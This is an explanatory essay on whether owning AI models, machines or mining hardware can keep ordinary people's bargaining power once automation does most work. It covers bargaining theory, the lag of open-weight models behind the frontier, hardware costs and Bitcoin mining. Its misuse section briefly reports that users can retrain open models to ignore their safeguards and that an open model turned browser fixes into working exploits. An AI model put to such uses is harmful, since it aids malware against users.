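# Can widely owned automation preserve ordinary people's bargaining power?

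## What bargaining power is, and why ownership might preserve it

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms from other people because you would lose little if you refused a deal, or they would lose a lot. Most adults in modern economies get it largely from their work. An employer who loses a welder has to find another, and a government whose workforce stops cooperating loses output and tax revenue, so both have a reason to offer workers something in return. If machines come to do most paid work, that reason weakens, however much the economy produces.

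Economists, and more recently writers on artificial intelligence (AI), have proposed several remedies. One is to tax the owners of the machines and pay everybody else an income. Another is to spread ownership, so that ordinary people have AI models on their computers, solar panels on their roofs, shares in automated firms, or part of a cooperative or common workshop. The hope is that someone who owns a productive machine can still afford to refuse an offer. Whether that hope is justified depends on what a refusal achieves, which bargaining theory helps explain.

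### The bargaining rule

A party's outside option is what it would have without a deal. Withholding means refusing to supply labour, a machine or its output in order to win better terms. A good outside option makes refusal bearable for the person who refuses, while withholding works by causing the other side a loss.

The standard model of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two parties who can gain by cooperating in more than one way, such as an employer and a labour union. The baseline is what each would have without cooperating. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that this baseline has a special status because either party can bring about disagreement alone, while an agreement needs the consent of both.

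Nash then set conditions for a reasonable outcome. The parties should not settle for one agreement when another would suit both of them better. Taking away options they would not have chosen anyway should change nothing. Parties in identical positions should get identical results, and the arbitrary units in which one measures each party's satisfaction should not matter. Exactly one rule meets all these conditions: pick the agreement that makes the product of the two parties' gains over the baseline as large as possible. When they can pay each other in money, and an extra pound is worth about the same to each of them at any point in the range, this comes down to an equal split of the gain:

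what a party gets = its own outside option + ½ × (joint output − both outside options)

Suppose a worker and a firm can produce 100 together. The worker could get 40 elsewhere and the firm could make 30 without her. The gain from agreeing is 100 − 40 − 30 = 30, each side takes 15 of it, and the worker ends up with 55 and the firm with 45. (The product of the gains is 15 × 15 = 225. Splitting the same 30 into 10 and 20 would give only 200.)

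Now suppose a new machine lets the firm make 90 alone. Other employers can buy it too, so the worker's outside option falls to 5. Together they can still produce 100, but the gain from agreeing is now only 5, so she gets 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. Her pay has fallen by 47.5, of which 17.5 is due to her worse outside option and 30 to the firm's ability to produce more without her.

In this example the firm still hires the worker, but the threat of using the machine instead weakens the worker's bargaining position, even if the machine never runs. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found signs of this effect in a large American household survey combined with an index of how easily firms could automate each job. Wages were lower where automation was a threat, even where no firm had adopted the technology. The effect was stronger in labour markets with more union activity, which is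 roughly what one would expect if the threat lowers wages through bargaining.

Now suppose the worker owns a machine that earns 30. She will refuse any offer below 30, and the firm will refuse to keep less than 90. Since they can make only 100 together, they won't reach a deal. She lives on the 30, which is four times what the firm was paying her, but she has no claim on the firm's 90. If her machine runs without her attention, she can keep the job as well and have 37.5, but the firm still pays her only 7.5 of that.

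The result changes if the firm needs what her machine makes. Suppose the two of them produce 100 with the machine, the firm would make only 50 without it, and she could still earn 30 by selling elsewhere. Agreeing gains them 20, and if they split that evenly, she gets 40. If the firm could make nothing without her, she would get 65. Her machine is equally productive in every case. Owning it raised the least she would accept to 30, and she gets more than that because the firm would be worse off without a deal.

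But if a hundred of her neighbours own the same machine, the firm can buy from one of them instead. Her refusal then costs the firm almost nothing, and she is back near 30. So the wide ownership that raises everybody's floor also makes each owner easier to replace, unless the owners can hold out together.

### How well the rule describes real wages

An equal split is an assumption, and probably one that is generous to the worker. Nash assumed that both sides were fully rational, equally skilled at bargaining and well informed about each other. Kıbrıs describes weighted versions of the rule for parties who are less evenly matched. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies of how much workers share in their firms' gains, which suggest that they keep only about a tenth. At one tenth, the worker in the example would get 43 before the machine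 arrives and 5.5 afterwards. Economists often call this weight "bargaining power", but in everyday use the phrase also covers outside options, which affect the result far more in this example.

Fear that negotiations will break down can also weaken a bargainer's position. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country joining the European Union that wants to keep a high tariff, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Union wants a low one. If both sides are indifferent to risk, they settle on one half. If the country is averse to risk and nothing else changes, they settle on one third. A person with nothing to fall back on plausibly resembles the risk-averse country. Owning a machine would then also help by making that person more able to risk having no deal.

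The best direct test of these ideas is discouraging. Austria raised unemployment benefits for some groups of workers and not for others in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001, and Jäger and colleagues compared the groups' later wages. Austria is a good test case because workers who quit can also claim benefits, after a 28-day wait, so a higher benefit reduces the income they lose by quitting. Under the researchers' calibration of the standard rule, an extra dollar of benefits should have raised wages by 39 cents, or by 24 to 48 cents in the later version of the study. The actual effect was under one cent, and the data rule out an effect above three cents.

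Bargaining with rival job offers, rather than the prospect of unemployment, does not seem to explain why wages responded so little. People who had just come out of unemployment would mostly have had no rival offer, and their wages did not respond either. Another possible explanation, which Jäger and colleagues call promising, is that each side threatens to drag out the talks rather than end the relationship, as in a model by the economists Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom. For a worker, this is much closer to threatening to strike than threatening to resign. Each side's bargaining power then depends on how much the delay would hurt it and the other side.

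This slightly weakens the case for owning machines as a way to preserve bargaining power. In the bargaining rule, an income that people receive only if they give up the job works just like an unemployment benefit, so a modest one may do little to raise its owner's wage, though it would still be an income. But the Austrian reforms changed benefits only for particular groups, and by at most a few tens of per cent in the largest case that Jäger and colleagues highlight. That is a much smaller change than giving a whole population enough to live on indefinitely, and they warn that their evidence may not carry over to long-run or economy-wide changes.

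### The case for owning the machines

In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, published by IZA World of Labor, the Harvard labour economist Richard Freeman makes a simple argument for spreading ownership. If you own a robot that can take over your job and earn what you now earn, you keep your earnings and get your time back. If somebody else owns the same robot, they collect your old pay while you are out of work and looking for a worse-paid job. Freeman warns that without a stake in the technology, "workers will become serfs working on behalf of the robots' overlords".

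He doubts that the older remedies will be enough. Unions once won workers a share of rising productivity, but they have weakened across the rich countries. Welfare states redistributed income, but tight budgets and ageing populations now limit what most of them can do. He sees owning capital as the remaining option.

Freeman (2018), in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work…*, proposes three "laws of robo-economics". Robots become better substitutes for people over time. They also become cheaper, which pushes down wages wherever the two compete. The effect on incomes depends on who owns the technology, so workers lose out if someone else owns the robots that do their jobs. Freeman worries about what jobs will pay, but he doesn't expect them to disappear. He expects firms to keep hiring people for whatever people do at lower cost than machines, even if machines are better at everything.

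Freeman's second law casts doubt on the thought experiment's assumption that your robot will go on earning your old wage. If robots keep getting cheaper, other people will buy them too, competition will push down the price of the work, and your robot will earn little more than its upkeep. Economists call income above what is needed to keep an asset in use a rent, and an asset earns one only while it is scarce. A taxi licence earns a rent in a city that issues few of them, but a sewing machine mostly does not, because anyone can buy one. So a person who wants to live off assets needs to own some that stay scarce, or a great many that don't. Freeman wants wider profit-sharing and employee shareholding, but he reckons they might add only about 5% to the median income, so he also wants pension funds and public investment funds to hold capital for workers and citizens.

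Freeman's argument is mostly about income, while the economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes one about power. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) distinguishes AI that automates what people already do from AI that augments people by letting them do things they could not do before. It argues that people whom technology augments remain indispensable and so keep their bargaining power in the labour market and in politics, while people whom it replaces lose that power. A fully automated economy could still share its output widely, but those living on their share would be poorly placed to resist if the people in control of the technology decided to cut it. Brynjolfsson calls this outcome the Turing Trap, "an equilibrium where those without power have no way to improve their outcomes", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by how well they imitate people.

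He offers free trade as a precedent. Economists proposed opening markets and compensating the people who lost as a result, but the winners gained power and then dropped the compensation.

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory based on the fact that no contract can provide for everything. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, whoever owns the asset decides what happens to it and can take it away, which improves the owner's position in every negotiation. Brynjolfsson's essay applies this to knowledge. While useful knowledge was in people's heads, nobody could buy it outright, and it gave those people higher pay and some say in decisions. Once a firm has the knowledge in digital form, the firm can own it and gain the power that comes with it. But this requires the asset to be indispensable, so on this account a person gains little leverage from owning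 a machine that others can easily replace.

Brynjolfsson's remedy is to steer technology towards augmentation rather than automation, partly through the tax system. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction vague and little tested. Brynjolfsson's model of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of simply installing robot cashiers. The paper asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether the machines in its warehouses augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. It also argues that the framing hides the option of democratic control over the technology. These objections seem largely right insofar as they concern sorting technologies into two categories, and Brynjolfsson concedes in a footnote that the line can be hard to draw in practice. But they don't refute his point about dependence.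 If anything, the warehouse example supports it, because the subcontracted workers lack an asset that Amazon would miss.

The broadest version of the argument also covers governments. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, starts from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to treat their citizens badly. A government funded by taxes on its people's work benefits from educating them, keeping them healthy and leaving them free to be productive, while one funded by oil has less reason to do so. Drago and Laine expect AI that can do nearly all work to put every government and large company in the oil state's position. They argue that citizens can bargain today because their leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people", and that leaders who no longer need the people will lose their incentive to invest in them.

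*Resources and Responsiveness*, a philosophical paper on the resource curse, describes the citizen's exit option as a chance to withhold fiscal, electoral or military support from the government. Oil revenue makes withholding taxes nearly useless, because the government barely depends on them. Automated armies would make withholding military support similarly ineffective. Citizens would then have only their votes to withhold, and how well votes alone protect people is a separate and harder question.

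The comparison with oil states is suggestive but settles little. Scholars still dispute how strong the resource curse is and how it works, and *Resources and Responsiveness* notes wide agreement that domestic institutions play a crucial part in whether it occurs. Norway had a working democracy before it had oil, and its people have benefited greatly from the oil. Results vary even among autocracies. Oman spent heavily on public services, while Equatorial Guinea, with broadly similar resource income per head, left most of its people poor. So a loss of leverage may leave people dependent on their rulers' choices without determining what those choices will be. Drago and Laine do not think the outcome is inevitable either. Part of their answer is to spread the ownership and control of AI itself, and *The Intelligence Curse* cites the personal computer as a technology that might have stayed in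 the hands of large organisations but did not.

### Income, control and leverage

"Ownership" has several meanings in these arguments. Freeman uses the word for anything from full ownership of a firm, including a vote on how it is run, to a claim on a stream of profits with no say in decisions. It helps to distinguish the income an asset brings, control over what the asset does, and the leverage it gives the owner over other people.

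Ownership can bring income, control and leverage, but not always all three. A retired teacher with money in an index fund draws dividends from thousands of automated warehouses. She has no say in how they run, and if she sells her shares, someone else buys them and the warehouses carry on. A household with solar panels and a battery has a smaller electricity bill and controls when the equipment runs, but the company that runs the grid may not notice if the household disconnects. The owner of the only ferry across a river has income, control and a good deal of leverage. Leverage does not always require ownership, since a crane operator can stop a port without owning any of it.

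What people need to own depends on the danger. Freeman's problem is that pay moves from workers to machines, so people need another income, which a claim on profits can provide. Brynjolfsson's problem is that people living on a share of the output depend on whoever controls the technology. A claim on profits alone does not solve this, because it works only if courts and company boards honour it. A machine kept at home is harder to take away. Drago and Laine's problem is that the powerful stop needing anybody else. Even a machine at home does not solve this if nobody outside the household needs it. It might keep its owner fed, but it would give a government no new reason to listen to her.

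### Four questions to ask of any machine

People have tried versions of this proposal before, so it has a track record. Weavers have owned their looms, drivers their lorries, and farmers their electricity companies. Households now own solar panels and computers that can run AI models. Four questions help determine whether this kind of ownership protects people.

**Can the small machine compete on cost?** Many kinds of production have economies of scale: the cost per unit falls as the producer or plant gets larger. If a factory makes something for 8 and a home machine makes it for 12, competition between factories will eventually bring the price below 12, and the home machine will stop earning. It may still be worth having for the household's own use, because it saves them the full retail price, including delivery, taxes and the seller's margin. Producing for themselves can therefore protect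 a minimum living standard even when selling to others can't.

**Who controls what the machine depends on?** A machine needs inputs such as fuel, parts or software, and usually a way to reach customers. Suppose the machine that earns 30 works only with a licence from a single supplier, and its owner would have 5 without the licence. If the supplier would earn nothing from that licence without a deal, the two bargain over a gain of 25. An equal split leaves the owner with 17.5 and gives the supplier 12.5, even though the supplier doesn't own the machine.

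Owners' bargaining power depends partly on how much others would lose if the owners withheld their machines. One owner among thousands can rarely do any damage alone, so it matters whether owners can act together, how quickly buyers can find a substitute, and how long each side can hold out. The owners' own losses matter too, because someone who needs this week's earnings to pay for the machine can't afford to switch it off.

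Ownership of machines may not stay as widely spread as labour. Everybody is born with some capacity to work, and nobody can sell their future work outright as they can sell a loom or a share. People sell machines when they are short of money, and larger producers often have the cash to buy them. The United States gives some idea of how concentrated ownership can become. In the figures Freeman cites, the richest 1% hold 35% of the country's wealth, about three times the share of income from work that goes to the top 1% of earners.

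## Personal AI models on home computers

The most direct way for ordinary people to own automation is to run AI on their own computers. A personal model is an AI model that runs on hardware its user owns and follows that user's instructions. People don't have to train one themselves, because several companies publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone may download and run these open-weight models. The most capable models at any given time, known as frontier models, mostly come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

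A household with a good enough model of its own need not accept whatever terms those companies offer, so it might get better ones. It might also put the model to work and live on the income, but the evidence for that is a good deal weaker.

### How far home models trail the frontier

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It uses an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. For each day in the period, Epoch found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the lag.

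The researchers tested whether a model was "clearly better" by resampling the test scores many times and recalculating the index each time, since the index depends on which scores go into it. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This standard is lenient because a model can meet it while probably still being a little worse. When the researchers required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

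Epoch gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. The leading developers of closed models also do not always release their best models, so the comparison covers only models that outsiders can test.

Most other measurements of the lag are a little longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills as of October 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested models on coding, research and office work, and found that open-weight models matched two leading closed models after 4.8 and 6 months. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on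 the same tests, but the researchers still prefer Fable for their own daily work.

Cloutier and colleagues also think the gap is closing, because in each new era of AI development open-weight models have taken about half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, is more sceptical, although he builds open models. He estimates that the gap has held steady at about six months and expects six to nine months to remain normal. His view seems to fit the evidence better. The halving trend is based on only three eras and depends on a judgement about which model began each one, and Epoch's own average gap rose slightly, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in 2026.

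But most of these open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) describes a hobbyist who ran it on a home-built server at 3.11 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes more than five minutes. Many current models also reason at length before they answer, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take nearly two hours.

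In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how far the models a more ordinary enthusiast could run lagged behind frontier models. It set the size limit at about 40 billion parameters, the most that would fit in the memory of the best gaming graphics card of the day, NVIDIA's RTX 5090. It then compared the trend line for the best models under that limit with the trend line for frontier models. The lag was six to eight months on three measures and about twelve months on a fourth, which records which answers people prefer. Epoch AI, too, warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

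That estimate is old for this field, but a newer model suggests that it still roughly holds. Qwen3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters and fits on such a card. It scores 90.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, according to *Qwen3.8 27B*, a page on the AI model marketplace OpenRouter. The best score in Epoch's data from a year earlier was 87%. Qwen does badly on some newer tests, though. It completes about 80% of the tasks in version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer, but under 6% of those in version 4.0. The newer version is presumably harder for every model, but the science score is not enough to show that a household running Qwen has the equal of last year's frontier model in every respect.

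### What the hardware costs

Memory largely determines which models a home computer can run, because a model's weights have to fit in it. People usually compress the weights to about half a byte each, which slightly reduces quality, so a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes (GB). StorageReview (2026), a hardware-testing site, describes two ways to provide the memory. Some machines give a single chip a large shared pool, typically 128 GB. Others use separate graphics cards, whose memory is smaller but usually much faster.

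Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) compares six machines with 128 GB of memory on sale in the United States on 28 November 2026. The cheapest, with an AMD chip, cost $3,499.99. Those with NVIDIA chips cost from $5,999, for one that had sold out, to $7,901. A top gaming desktop can cost more than any of them. Kampman's *Save $2,400 on a tricked-out Corsair RTX 5090 prebuilt* (2026) recommends one discounted to "less than $10K".

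Data centres also need memory chips, and their demand has contributed to a shortage. The expansion of the large AI companies therefore raises the price of the equipment a household would need to run AI without them. Intel launched a 32 GB card suited to AI work at $949 in March 2026, but StorageReview found it selling for over $1,100, which it attributed to a market-wide memory crunch. A competing NVIDIA card with only 24 GB had passed $2,000.

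Better models have more than made up for this so far. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that Apple's most expensive laptop, which had 128 GB of memory throughout, could run at a usable speed. The best model's score on one widely used index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. These scores are for uncompressed models, so a laptop would do slightly worse. Part of the gain came from "sparse" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. One that OpenAI released in 2025 has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion at a time, so it runs several times faster on the laptop than an older 70-billion-parameter model that uses them all. Small models also improved a great deal. One with 27 billion parameters scored 46, almost level with the best, and needs only 15 GB of memory.

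### Why shared servers are cheaper

A model that isn't sparse uses all of its weights to write each token, so the processor has to read the whole model from memory every time. For Qwen3.8 27B, that means moving around 15 GB per token. The memory on Intel's card can deliver 608 GB a second, which limits the model to about 40 tokens a second. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports a test in which a $4,000 Corsair machine with this card wrote 19.8 tokens a second for a single user, about half that limit.

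The arithmetic is quick compared with reading the weights, so much of the processor is idle. If eight people send requests at once, the machine can read each weight once and apply it to all eight. In the same test, the Corsair machine produced a total of 35.4 tokens a second for eight simultaneous requests, and an ASUS machine went from 13.1 for one request to 40 for eight. Each user gets a slower answer, but each token costs less to produce. A data centre has many more users and faster chips, so it can process far more requests together before the arithmetic, or the memory each conversation needs, becomes the bottleneck.

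A household rarely has eight requests waiting, and for most of the day it has none, but its machine costs the same however little it is used. A hosting company serves people who work and sleep at different hours, so it can keep its chips in use.

Suppose a $4,000 machine generates 20 tokens a second and is worthless after three years. In constant use, it would generate about 1.9 billion tokens over that time, at about $2 per million. If the household uses it 5% of the time, a little over an hour a day, it generates only 95 million tokens, at about $42 per million. Electricity adds about 50 cents per million tokens if the machine draws 250 watts and power costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

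In late November 2026, OpenRouter listed 23 hosts for the same model. Their prices per million output tokens compare with the home machine's cost as follows.

| Way of running Qwen3.8 27B | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|
| Home machine, 5% use | $42 |
| Home machine, 25% use | $8.50 |
| Home machine, constant use by one person | $2.10 |
| Home machine, eight requests at once, constantly | $1.20 |
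| Dearest host | $3.20 |
| Median host | $2.20 |
| Cheapest host | $0.45 |

(The home figures leave out electricity. The hosts also charge for the text they read, at under $1 per million tokens and in many cases under 10 cents.)

At 5% use, a household would spend $4,000 to produce what it could buy from the median host for about $210, plus a charge for the text it sends. The median host is also about three times as fast. Running a model at home compares better for people who already own a suitable computer for games or work, since they pay only for electricity. Someone who needs to buy only the card would pay about $12 per million tokens at 5% use.

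The table also shows that home computers are at a disadvantage mostly because they sit idle. A household whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) worked around the clock on several tasks at once could match or beat the typical host, even after paying for electricity. Owners could also try to rent out their computers' idle hours, much as home Bitcoin miners sold their computing power. Either way, they would need to find work for the computer that somebody will pay for.

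### Does owning a model give anyone leverage?

Owning a personal model gives people a better outside option as customers. If an open-weight model does a task equally well, a company can't charge much more for that task than it costs to run the model. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that open-weight models will turn AI into a commodity, which they say would be disastrous for the frontier companies' profit margins. Customers would, on the whole, benefit from those lower margins.

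Most of this protection, however, comes from the hosts. If a frontier company doubles its prices, its customers can move to a host that charges $2.20 rather than run a model at home for $42. The home machine matters when the hosts won't serve a household, perhaps because a government has forbidden it or a company has closed the household's account. A personal model is therefore rather like insurance. It could easily be worth $4,000 to a journalist or an opposition party, but that is a high premium for most households in ordinary times.

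Privacy is another reason to pay for a personal model, and it bears directly on bargaining. Real negotiators, unlike the parties in Nash's bargaining model, can hide how badly they need a deal. People who use an AI model to prepare for a pay negotiation, a divorce or the sale of a business tell it this. If the model runs on their own computer, the information stays at home as long as they keep the machine secure.

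Drago and Laine want a personal model not only to keep its user's secrets but also to learn that person's judgement, taste and unwritten knowledge in detail, and then act for them throughout the economy. They complain that companies mostly train models to respect a general notion of human values, or a corporate policy, and leave each user to steer with instructions. Each agent would belong to one person, who would receive its earnings and pay personal income tax on them. Drago and Laine would also forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards, so that the chain of ownership always ends in a person.

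Drago and Laine's argument relies on people knowing things that others don't. A builder may know which houses in town have bad foundations, and a small exporter may know which customers pay late. If AI makes reasoning abundant, they expect the scarce resource to be information for it to work with. They therefore want people to collect their own data, adapt models to it and keep it away from the large AI companies. This would turn Brynjolfsson's argument about knowledge to the worker's advantage, because she would digitize her own knowledge before a firm did.

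Some people could probably make a living this way, but their income would come from the knowledge. The model alone earns no rent, because anyone can copy it. Within fifteen weeks of Qwen3.8 27B's release, 23 companies were selling its output. Such competition pushes the price of the model's output towards the cost of running it, and a household's running costs are among the highest.

Under the bargaining rule, a freelancer makes no profit from running an agent that her client could run equally well himself. Suppose a client would pay up to $500 for a set of illustrations, and an agent can make them for $10 of computing. He comes out $490 ahead if he runs the agent himself, and the two of them share the same $490 if she runs it for him, so hiring her creates no gain to split. If she understands his customers and can direct the agent to produce something worth $600, hiring her adds $100, and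 an equal split leaves her with $50 after costs. She would get the same $50 if she rented the agent, as long as the rent were no more than her own running costs.

How often clients can do without the freelancer is changing quickly. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often people judged the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

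By these numbers, the freelancer keeps most of the projects for now, and a personal model may well make her faster at them. But the agent that scored 41.3% runs on Anthropic's servers, and her client can rent it by the hour. If she relies on a home model that trails the frontier by most of a year, her client has the stronger tool. She can rent the frontier model too, but then the machine at home isn't what keeps her in business.

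Drago and Laine accept that making people more productive is only a temporary fix. They hope it will last long enough for many people to acquire savings, skills and a stake in the AI economy, and they expected AI to take at least a few years to master vague, context-heavy work. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months makes that timeline look optimistic, at least for projects that people can do remotely.

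Withholding the model helps its owner even less. If she switches it off in protest, she loses the use of it, and everyone else can get the same answers from a host within seconds. A million owners acting together would do no better, since the hosts would still have the model. However, this kind of ownership should stay widespread, because nobody can monopolize weights that anyone can copy, and an owner who sells her computer in a bad year can download them again when she buys another.

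### Who trains the models and makes the chips

A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does next, which makes its owner safer than the owner of a machine that needs a monthly licence. But a model that nobody updates falls further behind the most capable models, so its owner depends on somebody to release the next one.

Companies release model weights when it suits them. Lambert recalls that the open-weight models people talked about used to come almost entirely from Meta, and that by early 2026 they all came from China. Epoch's data list Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only as an online service. Alibaba also withholds the weights of some Qwen models. If the Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, by choice or on their government's orders, households could keep their old models but would need another supplier for new ones.

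The open-weight developers in turn rely on the frontier companies. Lambert attributes much of their progress to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. He thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because models now learn more from practice on tasks. Still, a frontier company that stopped distillation might slow down the open-weight models that limit its prices.

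Households can't make their own chips either. Four of the six 128 GB machines that Voltgrid News compared use NVIDIA chips, and the other two use AMD chips. Apple's laptops had at most 128 GB of memory throughout the two years that *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* covers, so anyone who wanted to run a bigger model had to buy from someone else. Manufacturers can also lock a machine's software and so control what buyers do with it after the sale.

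The power this gives suppliers depends partly on whether AI is a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Training a frontier model is very expensive and serving one more customer costs little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib dispute that AI is a natural monopoly.

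The AI model market of 2026 does not look like a monopoly. Lambert counts four substantial providers of closed models. Cloutier and colleagues call OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly in AI agents, but one in which a new model has appeared every 51 days on average and open-weight competitors have caught up with particular models in about half a year. A single mid-sized model has 23 hosts, so running a finished model is not a natural monopoly. Vipra and Korinek predicted this intense competition among models behind the frontier. Their argument about monopoly concerns training at the frontier, where costs could still rise until only one or two firms can afford them.

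The dispute matters less to households than it might seem. If competition lasts, hosted AI stays cheap and a home machine adds little. A monopoly would make a home machine more valuable, but its owner might have no new models to run on it. Competition among AI companies also protects people only as buyers, because it doesn't give anyone a reason to buy what people's own machines produce.

### The misuse objection

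A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that people run themselves. Users can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Every release that strengthens households therefore also helps people who want to write malware or, if the model is capable enough, make biological viruses.

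Epoch's *Open-weight models* includes a worrying example from October 2026. When developers of the Firefox browser fix a security hole, the new code becomes public before users receive the update, and a skilled reader can identify the hole from the fix. The researchers gave such fixes to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For about $1,000 apiece, it turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, each requiring a single click from the victim.

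Drago and Laine accept that restricting powerful AI to a few companies or a government project would reduce misuse, but they argue that it would also create the concentration of power they most want to prevent. They would rather build defences against attacks. They want AI to be used to find security holes in software and rewrite old code. To guard against biological attacks, they want laboratories that make DNA to check their orders and customers, cities to test sewage for new pathogens, and buildings to disinfect their air with ultraviolet light. They want governments to pay for a crash programme modelled on the American one that produced Covid vaccines. They also expect that a catastrophe would lead governments to restrict AI, so anyone who cares about wide ownership has a reason to want these defences early.

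This is a fairly good answer for software. Firefox's developers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and defenders can run GLM 5.3 for the same $1,000. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind the strongest models in cybersecurity, defenders of important systems can also use a stronger model to search for flaws before most attackers have one. Small organisations with old software may not do this.

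The same head start is far too short in biology. No country could fit ultraviolet lamps in its offices and schools in half a year, and Drago and Laine acknowledge that clinical trials delay new vaccines and that screening of DNA orders was voluntary when they wrote. Until such defences exist, a government could reasonably let people download models like Qwen3.8 27B while forbidding the release of much stronger ones. Home models would then fall further behind the frontier, and frontier companies would have more room to raise prices.

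## Bitcoin mining: home computers against industrial sites

If a home computer's main handicap is that it sits idle, its owner could try selling the idle hours. Bitcoin, a digital currency, has offered a way to do this since 2009. Anyone can mine it without a licence or customers, and a given amount of computing earns the same wherever it happens. This makes mining a good test of whether households can earn an income from computing power when nobody can shut them out. It is also a harsh test, because miners sell only computing and can't earn more by offering local knowledge, judgement or privacy.

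### One processor, one vote

Bitcoin works without a bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of one ledger, and they have to agree on which payments came first, or somebody could spend the same coin twice. Miners settle the order by competing to add blocks of recent payments to the ledger. Each miner gathers payments into a block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a formula whose output nobody can predict. Miners keep trying different numbers, and the first to get an output below a set target adds its block and collects 3.125 new bitcoins plus the fees on the payments. Every 2,016 blocks the software resets the target, and with it the difficulty of mining, so that blocks keep arriving about ten minutes apart however much computing power people have added.

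Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Nakamoto, described the scheme in a 2008 paper, *Bitcoin*. The computers treat the longest chain, meaning the one with the most work behind it, as the true record, so each guess is also a vote on what happened. Nakamoto called this "one-CPU-one-vote", a CPU being a computer's main processor. Counting votes by internet address would have let anyone with thousands of addresses outvote everybody else, whereas processors cost money. But votes are widely spread only if the processors are.

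All the miners in the world share about 450 new bitcoins a day, at ten minutes a block, no matter how many machines they run. In *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining*, Ma, Gans and Tourky model mining as a race and show that, for a given reward, free entry alone determines how many resources go into it. As long as mining is profitable, people add machines and shrink everyone else's share, until the last miner to join barely breaks even. At that point, only miners with lower costs than the last one make a profit, and any with higher costs lose money.

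### Why mining left the house

In 2009 people mined on ordinary processors, which made perhaps ten million guesses a second. By the end of 2010 they were using graphics cards, which do many simple calculations at once and were dozens of times faster. From 2013 manufacturers sold chips that can only mine. One recent machine, the Antminer S21 XP, makes 270 trillion guesses a second, according to *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026).

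These chips made home computers useless for mining. Households can buy an S21 XP too, but they are at a disadvantage mainly because of the price of electricity, a miner's largest running cost. Industrial sites buy power in bulk, often next to a dam or a gas field, for much less than households pay.

Large buyers also tend to get new chips sooner. A new model earns the most in its first months, before widespread use raises the mining difficulty. A manufacturer can also run the machines itself before selling them. Bitmain, which makes the S21 XP, built the overwhelming majority of the world's mining machines and also operates AntPool, one of the largest groups of miners, according to Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain mining proxies*.

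Mining income also depends on luck. One S21 XP has about one chance in 3.8 million of winning any given block, so its owner would wait 73 years on average for a reward. A site with 10,000 of them would win a block every two or three days. Small miners therefore join pools, which date from 2010. A pool's operator assigns each member part of the guessing, and members send back their near misses as proof of work. The operator then divides the rewards in proportion to that work, less a fee. Pools give small miners a steady income, but in most pools members lose their vote because the operator decides what goes into the block.

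### How concentrated mining has become

Pool operators do not own most of the machines in their pools, so the size of a pool does not show who owns them. In 2021 the economists Makarov and Schoar linked Bitcoin addresses to real people and firms, then traced rewards from the largest pools to the miners who received them. The top 10% of miners controlled 90% of mining capacity, and about 50 miners, 0.1% of the total, controlled half, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin is concentrated with few investors*. If the researchers failed to link one miner's addresses to each other, they would have counted that miner as several small ones, so the true concentration may have been higher.

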